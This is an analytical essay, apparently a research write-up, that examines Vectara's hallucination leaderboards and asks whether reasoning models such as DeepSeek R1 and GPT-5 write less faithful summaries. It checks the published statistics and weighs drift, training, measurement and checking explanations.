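| o1 | 2.4% | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

R1's median is almost the same as V3's, so a typical R1 summary was about as faithful as a typical V3 summary. A minority of poor summaries pulled R1's mean down.

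V3's figures can't all be right. If a share $p$ of the scores lies below 0.5 and the mean of all the scores is $m$, the standard deviation is smallest when the low scores sit right at 0.5 and all the others share a single higher value. This gives a lower limit:

$$\sigma \ge (m-0.5)\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

For V3, with $p = 0.039$ and $m = 0.92$, the standard deviation must be at least about 0.08, but the published figure is 0.06. Rounding can't explain the difference. With a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.06, at most 2% of V3's scores could fall below 0.5, or about 20 summaries instead of 39.

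Vectara may have computed the standard deviation from a different sample or used a different cut-off for the rate, or 0.06 may be a misprint. The figure also looks odd next to the other models' figures, because GPT-4o had a much lower hallucination rate than V3 but its scores were spread almost twice as widely. The error probably doesn't affect the main finding, because R1's figures are consistent with one another and a true rate of 2% for V3 would widen the gap. But Vectara also pointed out that R1's standard deviation was four times V3's, and that comparison shouldn't be relied on.

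From the similar medians and the wide spread, Vectara guessed that R1 writes many more "borderline" summaries than V3, but many of R1's failures probably scored well below the cut-off. Suppose 85.7% of R1's summaries scored 0.90 and the other 14.3% scored just under 0.5. The mean would be 0.84 and the standard deviation 0.14. If the other 14.3% scored 0.3 instead, the mean would be 0.81 and the standard deviation 0.21, much closer to the published 0.82 and 0.23. Real scores don't fall into two neat groups, so this is only a rough check. The low-scoring summaries needn't have contained serious errors, since HHEM can score a summary very low because of one harmless detail that the source doesn't mention.

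### The same model with more and less reasoning

By August 2025 Vectara had scored more than a hundred models on the same documents, and a few of them appear in *Hallucination Leaderboard* at more than one reasoning setting:

| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% (thinking off) | 4.5% (thinking on) |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% (minimal effort) | 1.4% (high effort) |
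| o4-mini | 6.8% (low effort) | 5.1% (high effort) |

These comparisons are cleaner than the four pairs because only the amount of reasoning is meant to change. With more reasoning, GPT-5 and o4-mini had lower rates, and Claude's rate rose by only 0.1 points, or about one summary. If longer traces led models away from the source text, the rates in the right-hand column should be clearly higher.

GPT-5's rate fell by 3.5 points, more than twice the margin of error, even though its average summary grew from 84 to 96 words. The o4-mini results are less clear. The model's rate was 4.6% at the default setting, lower than at low or high effort, and the difference between low and high could be chance.

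The table is evidence against the idea that long traces are harmful in themselves, at least for short news documents. When Vectara gave R1's reasoning to V3, V3's rate didn't rise either. But the table can't rule out an effect of the training that teaches models to reason. OpenAI trained GPT-5 and o4-mini this way, and lowering the effort setting doesn't undo that training. If the training makes a model more likely to add things, it could do so at every setting.

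All six Qwen3 models can also work with or without a reasoning trace, but Vectara ran them only with thinking turned off, so it didn't compare the two modes.

Comparisons in press reports also depend on the reasoning setting. TechRadar gave ChatGPT-5's rate as 1.4%, 0.09 percentage points lower than GPT-4o's, a difference of about one summary in a thousand. The leaderboard lists 1.4% for GPT-5 at high effort, but at minimal effort its rate was more than three times GPT-4o's.

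### Why the ranking can't isolate reasoning

Reasoning models are spread across almost the whole August 2025 ranking. OpenAI's o3-mini at high reasoning effort had one of the lowest hallucination rates, 0.8%, while the larger o3 had 6.8%. xAI's Grok 4 had 4.8%, and R1 and the Qwen preview were near the bottom of the ranking.

Models without reasoning vary just as much. Claude 3 Sonnet hallucinated in 16.3% of its summaries and its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in 4.6%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest OpenAI model on the list, had a rate of 1.9%, less than half that of Claude Opus 4.1, a far more capable model. Even a routine update to DeepSeek's V3, in March 2025, doubled its rate to 8.0%.

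Other causes produce so much variation that a reasoning model's rank is very weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. Comparing the average for all the reasoning models with the average for all the others wouldn't solve the problem, because the two groups also differ in age, size and developer.

Semafor's headline that DeepSeek hallucinates "alarmingly more than other AI models" was true only of R1. DeepSeek's V3 was in the middle of Vectara's ranking, level with Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. R1's hallucination rate was very high for a leading model of 2025, though several older models from large companies had done worse, including Claude 2 at 17.4%.

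### A second leaderboard with a different order

Vectara has a separate leaderboard based on FaithJudge, the LLM judge that sees annotated summaries of the same article before it gives a verdict. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists results for twelve models. Here are eight of them next to their rates on the HHEM leaderboard:

| Model | HHEM leaderboard | FaithJudge leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
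| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 7.7% | 9.78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.0% | 11.94% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 1.2% | 11.94% |
| o3-mini (high) | 0.8% | 12.52% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 15.85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 16.05% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.0% | 16.44% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.3% | 20.74% |

R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1, has the highest rate of the eight according to HHEM and the lowest according to FaithJudge. The only models on the poster that did better were two other reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Flash at 6.26% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 6.65%.

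Vectara's own tests can support opposite conclusions about DeepSeek. The two leaderboards use different documents and different detectors, so these figures can't show which difference caused the reversal. FaithJudge's judgments matched human annotations much better than HHEM's did on hard passages, which is a reason to take its ranking seriously, but its annotated examples all came from models that don't reason. The models in the table are also mostly unrelated to one another, so FaithJudge's ranking doesn't show that reasoning makes summaries more faithful.

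### The 2025 relaunch

In late 2025, Vectara replaced the documents behind its main leaderboard because the best models' scores had become too close together for the old test to separate them well. The new dataset has over 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, from ten fields including law, medicine, finance and sports. Vectara classes about half of them as low in complexity, such as a first-person news article about panic attacks. The rest are more like its example from a processor manual, which explains how the state of certain pins determines the order in which the chip tries different ways of starting up.

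Vectara also rewrote the prompt. The old one told the model to stick to the passage and asked for "a concise summary". The new one sets four rules:

- Use only the information in the passage: "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge."
- Write only the summary, with no preamble or explanation.
- Never exceed 20% of the length of the original.
- Keep the tone of the passage.

A model that can't summarize the text is supposed to reply with a fixed sentence saying so. As before, refusals don't count toward the hallucination rate. Vectara reports each model's answer rate separately, and its chart of the 25 best models leaves out any that answered less than 95% of the time. On the old leaderboard, Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked near the top with a hallucination rate of 1.1%, even though it had summarized only 89.5% of the documents.

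The prompt's ban on inference is stricter than the ordinary definition of faithfulness. Suppose an article reports a profit of $5 million in the first quarter and $3 million in the second. The statement that profits fell follows from the article, so a detector built on entailment should accept it, but a model that obeys the prompt literally shouldn't write it. Reasoning models may find this rule harder to follow because reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming rewards them for drawing conclusions. Breaking the rule would raise their hallucination rate only if their conclusions went beyond what the article supports.

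Rates on the new articles were generally much higher than on the old ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then new and one of the strongest reasoning models, had a rate of 13.6%. Vectara named five other "thinking models" with rates above 10%: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b (an OpenAI model that anyone can download), Grok 4 and R1. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%. The rates for Mistral Large, DeepSeek-V3.2 and IBM's Granite 4 were not much higher.

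Some of these models had also taken the old test:

| Model | Old documents (August 2025) | New documents (late 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% to 4.9%, depending on effort | over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% |

gpt-oss-120b was slightly more faithful than Flash-Lite on the old documents, but on the new ones its rate of unfaithful summaries was at least three times Flash-Lite's. This is the best sign in Vectara's data that some reasoning models have a problem that doesn't show up when they summarize short news articles.

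Vectara changed the documents and the prompt at the same time, and may have changed the version of HHEM too, so any of these could be the cause. Vectara found that hallucination rates were consistently higher for complex articles and generally higher for longer ones. Longer articles may have higher rates partly because they allow longer summaries. A summary can be up to 20% of the article's length, or 6,400 tokens for the longest articles, and a single unsupported statement makes it count as a failure. If gpt-oss-120b used most of its allowance and Flash-Lite wrote a few sentences, gpt-oss-120b would have a higher hallucination rate even if both made the same number of errors per claim.

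The larger dataset reduces the role of luck. For a model with a true rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 0.7 points with 7,700 articles, compared with about 1.9 points with 1,006. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Flash-Lite is therefore not due to chance. But it doesn't measure the effect of reasoning, because the two models differ in size, generation and much of their training. Vectara's list of models above 10% is also limited as evidence, because it consists of notable thinking models and the announcement doesn't give a matching count of ordinary models that exceeded 10%.

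The most informative test would again compare one model at two levels of reasoning effort. The announcement doesn't say which level GPT-5 used, although effort made a difference of 3.5 points on the old documents. If high effort also lowered GPT-5's rate on long and complex articles, something other than the length of its reasoning would have to explain its poor result there.

### Vectara's commercial interest

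Vectara sells hallucination detection, and its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by recommending HHEM and the Vectara Hallucination Corrector to businesses. High hallucination rates for famous models are good publicity for both. Vectara also enters its own language model, Mockingbird 2 Echo, which had the fifth-lowest rate in August 2025, at 0.9%. Vectara built both the model and the detector that scored it, and could have used one to improve the other.

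None of this suggests that Vectara is biased against reasoning models in particular. It published the LLM judges' results for o1 although they contradicted its own detector, HHEM, and it warned against generalizing from R1 when a bolder claim would have attracted more attention. Vectara's interest matters more for the choice of detector, because it has a reason to prefer the interpretation that HHEM catches errors the LLM judges miss. Most of the gap between R1 and V3 depends on that interpretation.

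Outsiders can test it on the old results, because Vectara released the summaries behind them and anyone can score R1's and V3's again with a different detector. Vectara keeps the relaunched leaderboard's articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also prevents anyone else from checking whether Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% consists of invented facts or of details like "South Korean".

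## Four explanations and what each predicts

The Star's *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025) is a reprint of a New York Times article that brought Vectara's figures for R1 and o3 to a wide audience. The article combined them with OpenAI's results on short factual questions, so many of the explanations from that spring cover both misremembered facts and unfaithful summaries.

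One small error shows how the four explanations differ. Vectara gave R1 a news item about plants that police had found in "an elaborate grow house" in a warehouse near Ashbourne. R1's summary called it a "cannabis grow house", which is correct, but the item never names the plants. R1 may have introduced the word while reasoning (drift), or its training may have done nothing to discourage additions like this (training). The word may matter only because Vectara counts true additions as errors (measurement). Or it may be that reasoning normally helps prevent such errors, and a better model would have used its trace to catch the word (checking).

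### Drift

The case against reasoning itself can be put like this:

1. A reasoning model writes its summary from both the source text and its own trace, and the trace may be the longer of the two.
2. Reasoning about a subject brings related stored knowledge into the trace.
3. Each step of the trace is also a chance to misread the source or invent a detail.
4. The summary can draw on anything in the trace, and nothing reliably marks which parts came from the source.
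5. Therefore, other things being equal, a model that reasons for longer will put more unsupported additions into its summary.

Whitecross and Rahimi (2026), in *RecaLLM*, call the problem "lost-in-thought". They suggest that a trace fills up with words closely related to the subject, which distract the model when it has to copy something exactly from the supplied text. If R1's trace had mentioned cannabis several times, the word would have competed with the vaguer "plants" in the article. They propose letting the model pause while reasoning to copy the passage it needs word for word, rather than having it reason less.

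In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) describe how reasoning could bring up stored knowledge, though they study questions without documents. In what they call "factual priming", a model writes down facts related to the question, which makes the answer easier to retrieve. They consider this mostly a benefit, with the risk that an invented fact in the trace leads to an invented answer. In a summary, even a correctly remembered fact is an unsupported addition if the source doesn't contain it.

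*Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) claims that reasoning models draw less on supplied text. It counts anything in a response that the text doesn't entail as stored knowledge. This avoids guessing at what happens inside the model, but it puts remembered facts and invented claims in the same category.

Press coverage focused more on errors piling up. According to the New York Times article, a model can hallucinate at each step, and the errors can compound. In Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), Tim Sanders, an executive fellow at Harvard Business School, expected o3 and similar models to hallucinate more because they guess repeatedly and so "take more swings at the plate". He still disputed the suggestion that smarter models are getting worse.

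Errors in a trace affect the summary only if they get into it. Suppose a trace has $k$ steps, each step introduces an unsupported detail with probability $q$, and each such detail reaches the summary with probability $c$. If these events are independent, the summary contains at least one of the details with probability

$$1-(1-qc)^k$$

If a trace has 50 steps and each has a 1% chance of adding an unsupported detail, the chance that at least one such detail reaches the summary is 39% if every detail gets through and 5% if one in ten does. Drift therefore requires both long, error-prone traces and a model that is bad at keeping the errors out of its summary.

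There are two reasons to doubt that the trace makes the model less faithful to the source. First, *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) finds that reasoning models copy a lot of the prompt into their traces when they work on long mathematical problems. If they do the same with documents, a trace could bring the source's wording closer to the summary. Second, the visible trace may not be what produces the answer, as Aryo Pradipta Gema of the University of Edinburgh pointed out in the Times article. "Cannabis" could then appear in both the trace and the summary because R1 was likely to write it anyway.

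### Training

People who blame training start from the reward:

1. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming rewards correct final answers.
2. This reward never compares the model's sentences with a source text, so an unsupported sentence costs the model nothing.
3. The training changes the whole model, including the way it writes summaries. Habits that help with hard problems, such as bringing in outside knowledge, can carry over, and care with sources can fade.
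4. These changes are in the model's weights, so they remain however much or little the model thinks.
5. Therefore a reasoning model will add more than its non-reasoning relative even when its trace is short, and a different reward could prevent this.

Vectara leans toward this explanation. In its follow-up post, it concludes that reasoning probably isn't the main cause of R1's errors and suggests that R1 "overhelps", adding relevant details even when told to keep to the source. It says R1's training may be the reason but calls this a guess.

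Laura Perez-Beltrachini, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, told the Times that models trained in this way "start focusing on one task" and forget others. R1 doesn't fit this account neatly, because it shares only a base model with V3 and so can't have forgotten what V3 learned in later training. R1 may have learned less about keeping to a source, or forgotten some of what its own earlier training stages taught it.

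Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, describe a more specific mechanism for questions about a supplied text. A model can misread the text in its trace and still give the right answer, by luck or from stored knowledge. An outcome reward then makes the whole response more likely, including the misreading. Nie and colleagues propose keeping the reasoning but using a detector to check each sentence of the trace against the text, and penalizing unfaithful ones. Their argument combines the training and drift explanations, since the reward reinforces misreadings in the trace.

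In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, Nathan Lambert discusses reasoning models in terms of "over-optimization", which happens when a training process is powerful enough to exploit gaps in its reward. A reward that doesn't take source texts into account won't penalize unfaithful summaries, but this gap only causes problems if the model gains something by exploiting it.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* attributes hallucination to training and evaluation that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong or blank answer earns none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so even an unlikely guess scores better on average than a blank. This explanation applies to language models in general. It would explain why R1 did worse than V3 only if reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers strengthens the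 incentive to guess.

The weakest step in the training argument is inferring that unsupported additions became more common because training didn't penalize them. A missing penalty can explain why a habit persists, but not how it began. R1's training on ordinary writing could also have either discouraged or encouraged such additions.

### Measurement

Another possibility is that the gap owes most of its size to the way Vectara counts:

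1. Many of the details that R1 adds are true, and readers would accept them.
2. Whether a true addition is an error depends on the definition. "Cannabis" breaks Vectara's rule that a summary must rest on the passage alone, but a newspaper editor might prefer the more specific word.
3. Detectors differ in how often they flag such additions, and HHEM flags far more of R1's summaries than LLM judges do.
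4. Therefore the gap between R1 and V3 is large only when true additions count as errors and HHEM does the counting.

Most of the material for this argument comes from Vectara, but Vectara presents HHEM's ability to catch true additions as a reason to use it. Bao and colleagues contributed the "benign" category, and Tamber and colleagues pointed out the limits of existing detectors. The full argument combines their points, but none of them argues that the gap is merely a product of measurement.

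OpenAI made a similar observation about a different kind of test, which asks questions about people and general facts. In its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, a document about the models' safety and testing, OpenAI reports that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes both more accurate and more inaccurate ones (OpenAI, 2025). Such a model is more likely to fail a test that rejects a whole response for one error, just as a longer summary is. OpenAI called for more research into the cause.

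Measurement can explain why the gap is large under one method and small under another, but we would still need something like drift or training to explain why R1 adds more true details than V3.

### Checking

The optimistic argument treats the trace as a place to catch errors:

1. Most unsupported additions are slips that would show up if the model compared its summary with the source.
2. A trace gives the model room to plan, draft and compare before the reader sees anything.
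3. Reinforcement learning makes models better at this kind of work. According to OpenAI's system card, its reasoning models learn to try different strategies and "recognize their mistakes".
4. The skill carries over from mathematics to documents.
5. Therefore reasoning should make summaries more faithful, and a reasoning model that does badly has some fault of its own.

OpenAI's public position is close to this. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, told the Times that "hallucinations are not inherently more prevalent in reasoning models", while acknowledging higher rates in o3 and o4-mini that the company was working to reduce. She denied that reasoning has to cause hallucinations but did not claim that it prevents them. *Why language models hallucinate* goes further, describing GPT-5 as hallucinating less, "especially when reasoning". OpenAI sells reasoning models, so it has an interest in this view.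 Neither statement is specifically about working from documents.

*Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) gives more concrete examples of what planning and checking could involve. It adapts several procedures that make a model reason explicitly about a summary. In one, the model notes the document's subject and most important information, and the summary's purpose and style, before writing. In another, it links every sentence of the summary to the source sentences that support it. In a third, it writes a draft, then evaluates and revises it until it finds nothing more to change or reaches a set number of rounds. A reasoning model could do any of this in its trace. If R1 had looked for a source sentence to support "cannabis", it would have found that the source mentions only "plants".

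Reasoning might also help without any explicit checking. Gekhman and colleagues argue that extra tokens give a model more computation before it answers, regardless of what the tokens mean. They make this argument about recalling facts, and it is an open question whether the extra computation would also help a model stay close to a document.

But a check removes only what the model identifies as a mistake. If R1 classified "cannabis" as a useful clarification, it could compare the summary with the article several times and still keep the word. Yuan and Zhang worry more broadly that a model that "over-thinks" a document may fill in gaps that don't exist, because summarizing means compressing a text, while solving a problem means deriving something new. Their view partly agrees with the drift explanation.

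### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these explanations can be true at once. A trace might introduce unsupported details and also help the model remove some of them, and the net effect would then depend on the model and the document. In the formula above, longer reasoning raises $k$, but if the model spends the extra steps on checking, $c$ falls. The measurement explanation is compatible with any of the other three because it concerns the size of the gap. The drift and checking explanations conflict only over whether the same model becomes less or more faithful when it reasons for longer.

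Drift and training are harder to separate, because R1 differs from V3 in both respects. Let $H(M, T)$ be the hallucination rate of model $M$ when it writes with trace $T$ available, and let $\varnothing$ stand for no trace. If $T$ is R1's trace, the gap between the two models is

$$H(\text{R1},T)-H(\text{V3},\varnothing) = \big[H(\text{V3},T)-H(\text{V3},\varnothing)\big] + \big[H(\text{R1},T)-H(\text{V3},T)\big]$$

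The left-hand bracket is the change in V3's rate when it receives R1's trace. The right-hand bracket is the difference that remains when both models have the same trace, so it must come from the models themselves. The drift explanation predicts that most of the gap is in the left-hand bracket, and the training explanation predicts that most of it is in the right-hand one. The split is imperfect because V3 may treat a trace in its prompt differently from its own reasoning, and because R1's training also shaped what the trace contains.

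Giving R1's trace to V3 is one of four tests that can help separate the explanations. A second is to raise a single model's thinking budget without changing its training. A third is to count only the harmful errors in the same summaries. The fourth is to train a model with a reward for faithfulness while letting it reason as before, which tests whether training can remove the problem. Success wouldn't prove that the old reward caused the problem, because the new one could also teach the model to write better traces or ignore bad ones.

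In the table, "rate" means the hallucination rate with true additions counted as errors, except in the row on harmful errors. "Gap" means the difference between a reasoning model and its non-reasoning relative.

| Test | Drift | Training | Measurement | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise one model's thinking budget | Rate rises | Rate changes little | Harmful errors change little | Rate falls |
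| Give a reasoning model's trace to its non-reasoning relative | Relative's rate rises | Relative's rate changes little | Any rise consists mostly of true additions | Relative's rate falls if the trace contains good planning or checks |
| Count only harmful errors | Gap narrows but remains, because traces also contain misreadings and inventions | Gap shrinks if the model has learned to add helpful detail, but remains if it has become careless with sources | Gap nearly disappears | Well-trained reasoning models make fewer harmful errors than their relatives |
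| Reward faithfulness in training and keep the reasoning | Much of the gap remains while traces stay long | Gap closes | Rate falls mainly because the model makes fewer true additions | Rate falls as the model learns to check against the source |

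## Whether true additions should count as errors

The share of the gap between R1 and V3 that is due to measurement depends on how many of R1's additions are harmless and whether harmless additions should count as errors. Bao and colleagues call a hallucination benign if it is clearly a hallucination but is "supported by world knowledge, common sense, or logical reasoning", and a reader finds it acceptable or even welcome.

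Under Bao and colleagues' definition, a true statement still counts as unwanted if it contradicts the passage. But the definition doesn't cover some true additions. Suppose a summary of a politician's job application mentions her well-known divorce. The addition is unwelcome, so it isn't benign, but it doesn't meet their definition of unwanted either, because it is true and doesn't contradict the passage.

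### Three of R1's additions

Besides the Weekly Idol summary, Vectara gives three examples of benign hallucinations by R1:

| Passage | R1 added | How R1 could have got there |
|---|---|---|
| "Rio (2011 film)" had a sequel, Rio 2 | "animated" | Background knowledge |
| Police found "plants" in "an elaborate grow house" | "cannabis" | A likely guess from the clues |
| Over 150,000 cases of a disease "as of 14 March" | "COVID-19" | Background knowledge that fits the figures |

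Nothing in the Rio passage suggests animation, so the model must have added that detail from stored knowledge, and anyone can check it. The summary also changed "released" to "premiered", a change Vectara doesn't mention. Films often premiere before their general release, so this change may be riskier than the added detail.

"Cannabis" is different because general knowledge can't confirm it. A police search, a grow house and an arrest make cannabis very likely, but the passage could be the same if the arrested man were a thief growing stolen rare cacti. R1 would presumably still write "cannabis", and the summary would link him to a drug crime he had nothing to do with. Whether the addition is benign depends on a fact that the passage doesn't contain.

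The COVID-19 passage mentions "the disease" but gives neither its name nor the year. Vectara calls the addition benign but says a reader can't infer the name from the article. FaithBench's annotators were stricter about a very similar passage, which reported 77,984 confirmed cases as of 22 February 2020, "including in all provinces of China". A summary called them cases "of the disease", and the annotators labeled this unwanted because the passage doesn't specify a disease. In the same set of examples, a summary that called *Finding Dory* a film, also without support from its passage, was labeled "benign". It's hard to find a standard that allows "film" and "COVID-19" but not "disease".

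Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, consider the "benign" label too vague and replace it with a category that ignores the reader's taste. Let $D$ be the source text, $E$ external knowledge about the world, and $s$ a sentence of the summary. The sentence is "out-dependent" if the source doesn't entail it but the source and external knowledge together do:

$$D \nvDash s \quad\text{and}\quad E \cup D \vDash s$$

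A sentence is "fabricated" if it doesn't contradict the source but doesn't follow from it either, even with external knowledge. Annotators had to cite a reliable web page for every out-dependent sentence. "Animated" easily meets this test. "Cannabis" meets it only if $E$ includes a news report of that raid, because general knowledge makes cannabis probable but doesn't entail it. The new category is clearer than "benign", but the label can still depend on how thoroughly the annotator searches.

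Many of Vectara's passages are fragments, which encourages additions like these. "The plants were found," for example, refers to an earlier sentence that is missing. More than a quarter of the passages come from XSum, a collection of BBC stories without their opening sentences, and Tamber and colleagues report that a quarter of the leaderboard's articles have 42 words or fewer. Bao and colleagues found that some models hallucinated more on shorter passages, often by adding information. A complete article would usually say that the plants were cannabis, so R1 might make fewer such additions when summarizing whole documents, although retrieval systems often give models fragments too.

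### The review of 50 pairs

Vectara took a random sample of 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged one model's summary and passed the other's. Five people then reviewed both summaries of each article:

| | Hallucinated | Benign | Not benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 46 | 33 | 13 |
| V3 | 19 | 7 | 12 |

R1 had 27 more hallucinated summaries than V3, and benign hallucinations account for 26 of the 27. The two models had almost the same number of harmful errors, meaning those that weren't benign. This is what we would expect if the measurement explanation were right, but the way Vectara chose the pairs limits what we can conclude from it.

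HHEM flagged exactly one summary in each pair. Vectara doesn't publish how many of those were R1's, but it reports that HHEM's verdicts matched the annotators' on 88% of R1's summaries and 70% of V3's, which is 44 and 35 out of 50. Given the counts in the table, HHEM must have flagged between 40 and 46 of R1's summaries and between 4 and 10 of V3's, so most pairs contained a flagged summary by R1 and one by V3 that had passed. That made a high total for R1 almost certain, and Vectara warns that the choice of pairs may have inflated R1's benign share.

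V3's results are more surprising. HHEM had passed at least 40 of V3's 50 summaries, and the same arithmetic shows that the annotators found hallucinations in 12 to 15 of those, or about three in ten. Across the whole leaderboard, HHEM flagged R1's summary but not V3's for at least 105 articles. If V3's summaries of those articles were as bad as the ones in the sample, HHEM missed hallucinations in 30 or more of them, compared with the 39 V3 summaries it flagged. These annotators would probably have found a rate well above V3's 3.9%.

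The sample also leaves out more than 800 articles where HHEM gave both models the same result, so the review couldn't show whether R1 made more harmful errors than V3 in those. Harmful errors appeared in 26% of R1's summaries and 24% of V3's, but with only 50 pairs, the margin of error on that difference is about 17 points.

It is tempting to combine the review with the leaderboard. The annotators considered 13 of R1's 46 hallucinated summaries harmful, and 12 of V3's 19. Applying those shares to HHEM's rates gives

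$$14.3\% \times \frac{13}{46} \approx 4.0\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 3.9\% \times \frac{12}{19} \approx 2.5\%$$

The gap between R1 and V3 shrinks from 10.4 points to 1.6, and both models' rates fall within the ranges the LLM judges gave (3.1% to 4.4% for R1 and 2.0% to 3.0% for V3). HHEM appears to count every addition, and the judges only the harmful ones.

But this is an illustration, not an estimate. HHEM's 3.9% covers V3 summaries that HHEM flagged, whereas HHEM had passed most of V3's 19 hallucinated summaries in the review. The two groups may contain different mixes of errors. The judges also miss many harmful errors, so their rates may resemble these figures by coincidence.

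It is safer to apply the review's results only to articles like those it sampled, where HHEM flagged one model's summary but not the other's. HHEM flagged about 144 of R1's summaries and 39 of V3's, so there were between 105 and 183 such articles, depending on how often it flagged both summaries of an article. If the review's results held across all of them, R1 would have 55 to 95 more benign failures than V3 and 2 to 4 more harmful ones. The margin of error on the harmful difference is 18 to 31 summaries in either direction. The review is therefore good evidence that benign additions make up much of the gap in HHEM's results, but weak evidence that the two models make the same number of harmful errors.

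### How well the detectors agreed with the annotators

Vectara then compared HHEM with three versions of an LLM judge on the same summaries. The plain judge was simply asked whether the summary contained hallucinations. A second version used the FACTS Grounding prompt and reasoned step by step, and a third also went through the summary sentence by sentence. The last three rows of the table are not from Vectara. They show how often some very crude rules would have agreed with the annotators:

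| Method | Agreement on R1 | Agreement on V3 |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 88% | 70% |
| Plain judge | 14% | 63% |
| Step-by-step judge | 17% | 67% |
| Sentence-by-sentence judge | 78% | 62% |
| Flag nothing | 8% | 62% |
| Flag everything | 92% | 38% |
| Flag all of R1's and none of V3's | 92% | 62% |

The plain judge did barely better than a rule that flags nothing, so it missed most of R1's additions. Checking each sentence separately worked much better on R1's summaries, but Vectara found this method too harsh on V3's.

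The table is weaker evidence of HHEM's accuracy than Vectara suggests. HHEM agreed with the annotators on 79 of the 100 summaries, but labeling every R1 summary unfaithful and every V3 summary faithful would have matched them on 77. HHEM's labels were already close to that pattern because Vectara used them to select the pairs.

Some evidence suggests that HHEM flagged R1's summaries for the right reason. Vectara measured how strongly each word influenced the score, and in the Rio summary the most influential word was "animated". It reports similar results for "cannabis" and "COVID-19". But these are only three examples, and HHEM does poorly on a broader test. Tamber and colleagues compared its ranking of ten models with a ranking based on human annotations, which counted benign and questionable hallucinations as well as unwanted ones. HHEM's leaderboard put 16 of the 45 pairs in the wrong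 order, while FaithJudge got six wrong.

### Why judges overlook true additions

A large language model used as a judge has usually learned the same facts as the model it is judging. If the judge has learned that Rio is animated, it may treat "the 2011 film" and "the 2011 animated film" as equivalent, and the summary doesn't mark "animated" as coming from outside the passage.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, show how strongly stored knowledge can affect a judge. They gave judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. Then they replaced the reference with a wrong answer, so a judge that followed instructions would accept candidates that matched it. GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement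 was an answer the judge itself would have given, so the judges evidently understood the task. Asking them to reason step by step didn't fix the problem.

Models trained to reason did much better. On the same questions, Qwen3-30B lost 49 points without thinking and 14 in its thinking version, while GPT-5 lost 2. *Task Matters* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o rejected an answer that the context supported but that was factually false, and suggests that stronger models may make the problem worse. However, its evidence for this trend comes from GPT-5.2 answering questions, whereas Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a judge.

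In those experiments, the reference contradicts what the judge has learned. "Animated" contradicts nothing, so a judge should be even less likely to notice it. Ding and colleagues tested this more directly by defining the out-dependent category in the judges' prompt, and the judges still labeled most out-dependent sentences as faithful. R1 caught 65% of the clearly unfaithful sentences, while V3 caught only 21%. R1 is apparently much better than V3 at recognizing unsupported statements when asked to look for them, even though HHEM finds more of them in R1's summaries than in V3's.

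### Reasons to count them

The simplest reason to count true additions as errors is that both of Vectara's prompts forbid them. A model that adds "animated" has failed to follow an instruction, even if the reader doesn't mind.

A reader who has only the source also can't tell a true addition from a guess. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) treats an answer as faithful when every claim in it can be traced to the supplied text. A reader who looks for "cannabis" in the article won't find it. If some additions are wrong, the reader has to check all of them elsewhere, which removes much of the benefit of having a source.

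The most important reason is that additions which are harmless in a test on old public news may be false elsewhere. If an unnamed disease spreads next year, a model trained before the outbreak could read a passage like the one above and write "COVID-19". A company's contract may differ from the usual terms on purpose, and its private records can contradict what is true of most companies. Suppose a model adds a detail to a share $a$ of its summaries and is right with probability $g$. The share of summaries with a false addition is then

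$$a\,(1-g)$$

With $a$ = 10% and $g$ = 95%, $a(1 - g)$ is 0.5%. If the same model is right only 60% of the time on private documents, the rate rises to 4%. A lenient test on public news would measure only the 0.5%.

An experiment on question answering suggests that such a drop is realistic. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, collected one web document for each of 1,000 factual questions and loaded them all into three commercial retrieval systems. The documents didn't contain the answers to 18 of the questions. The systems were asked each of these questions three times and should have declined every time, but they gave 74 answers, of which 45 were right and 29 wrong. Across all 1,000 questions, 97% to 98% of the systems' answers were right, so the problem barely showed in overall accuracy.

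The 39% error rate probably overstates the risk for summaries. The questions ask for obscure facts, which are harder to guess than the fact that Rio is animated. Most of the 74 answers also came from Google's product, which answered in 53 of its 54 trials. All three systems had reasoning turned off or set to a minimum, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning makes the habit worse. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product answered the fewest of these questions, although its lead over OpenAI's was within the margin of error.

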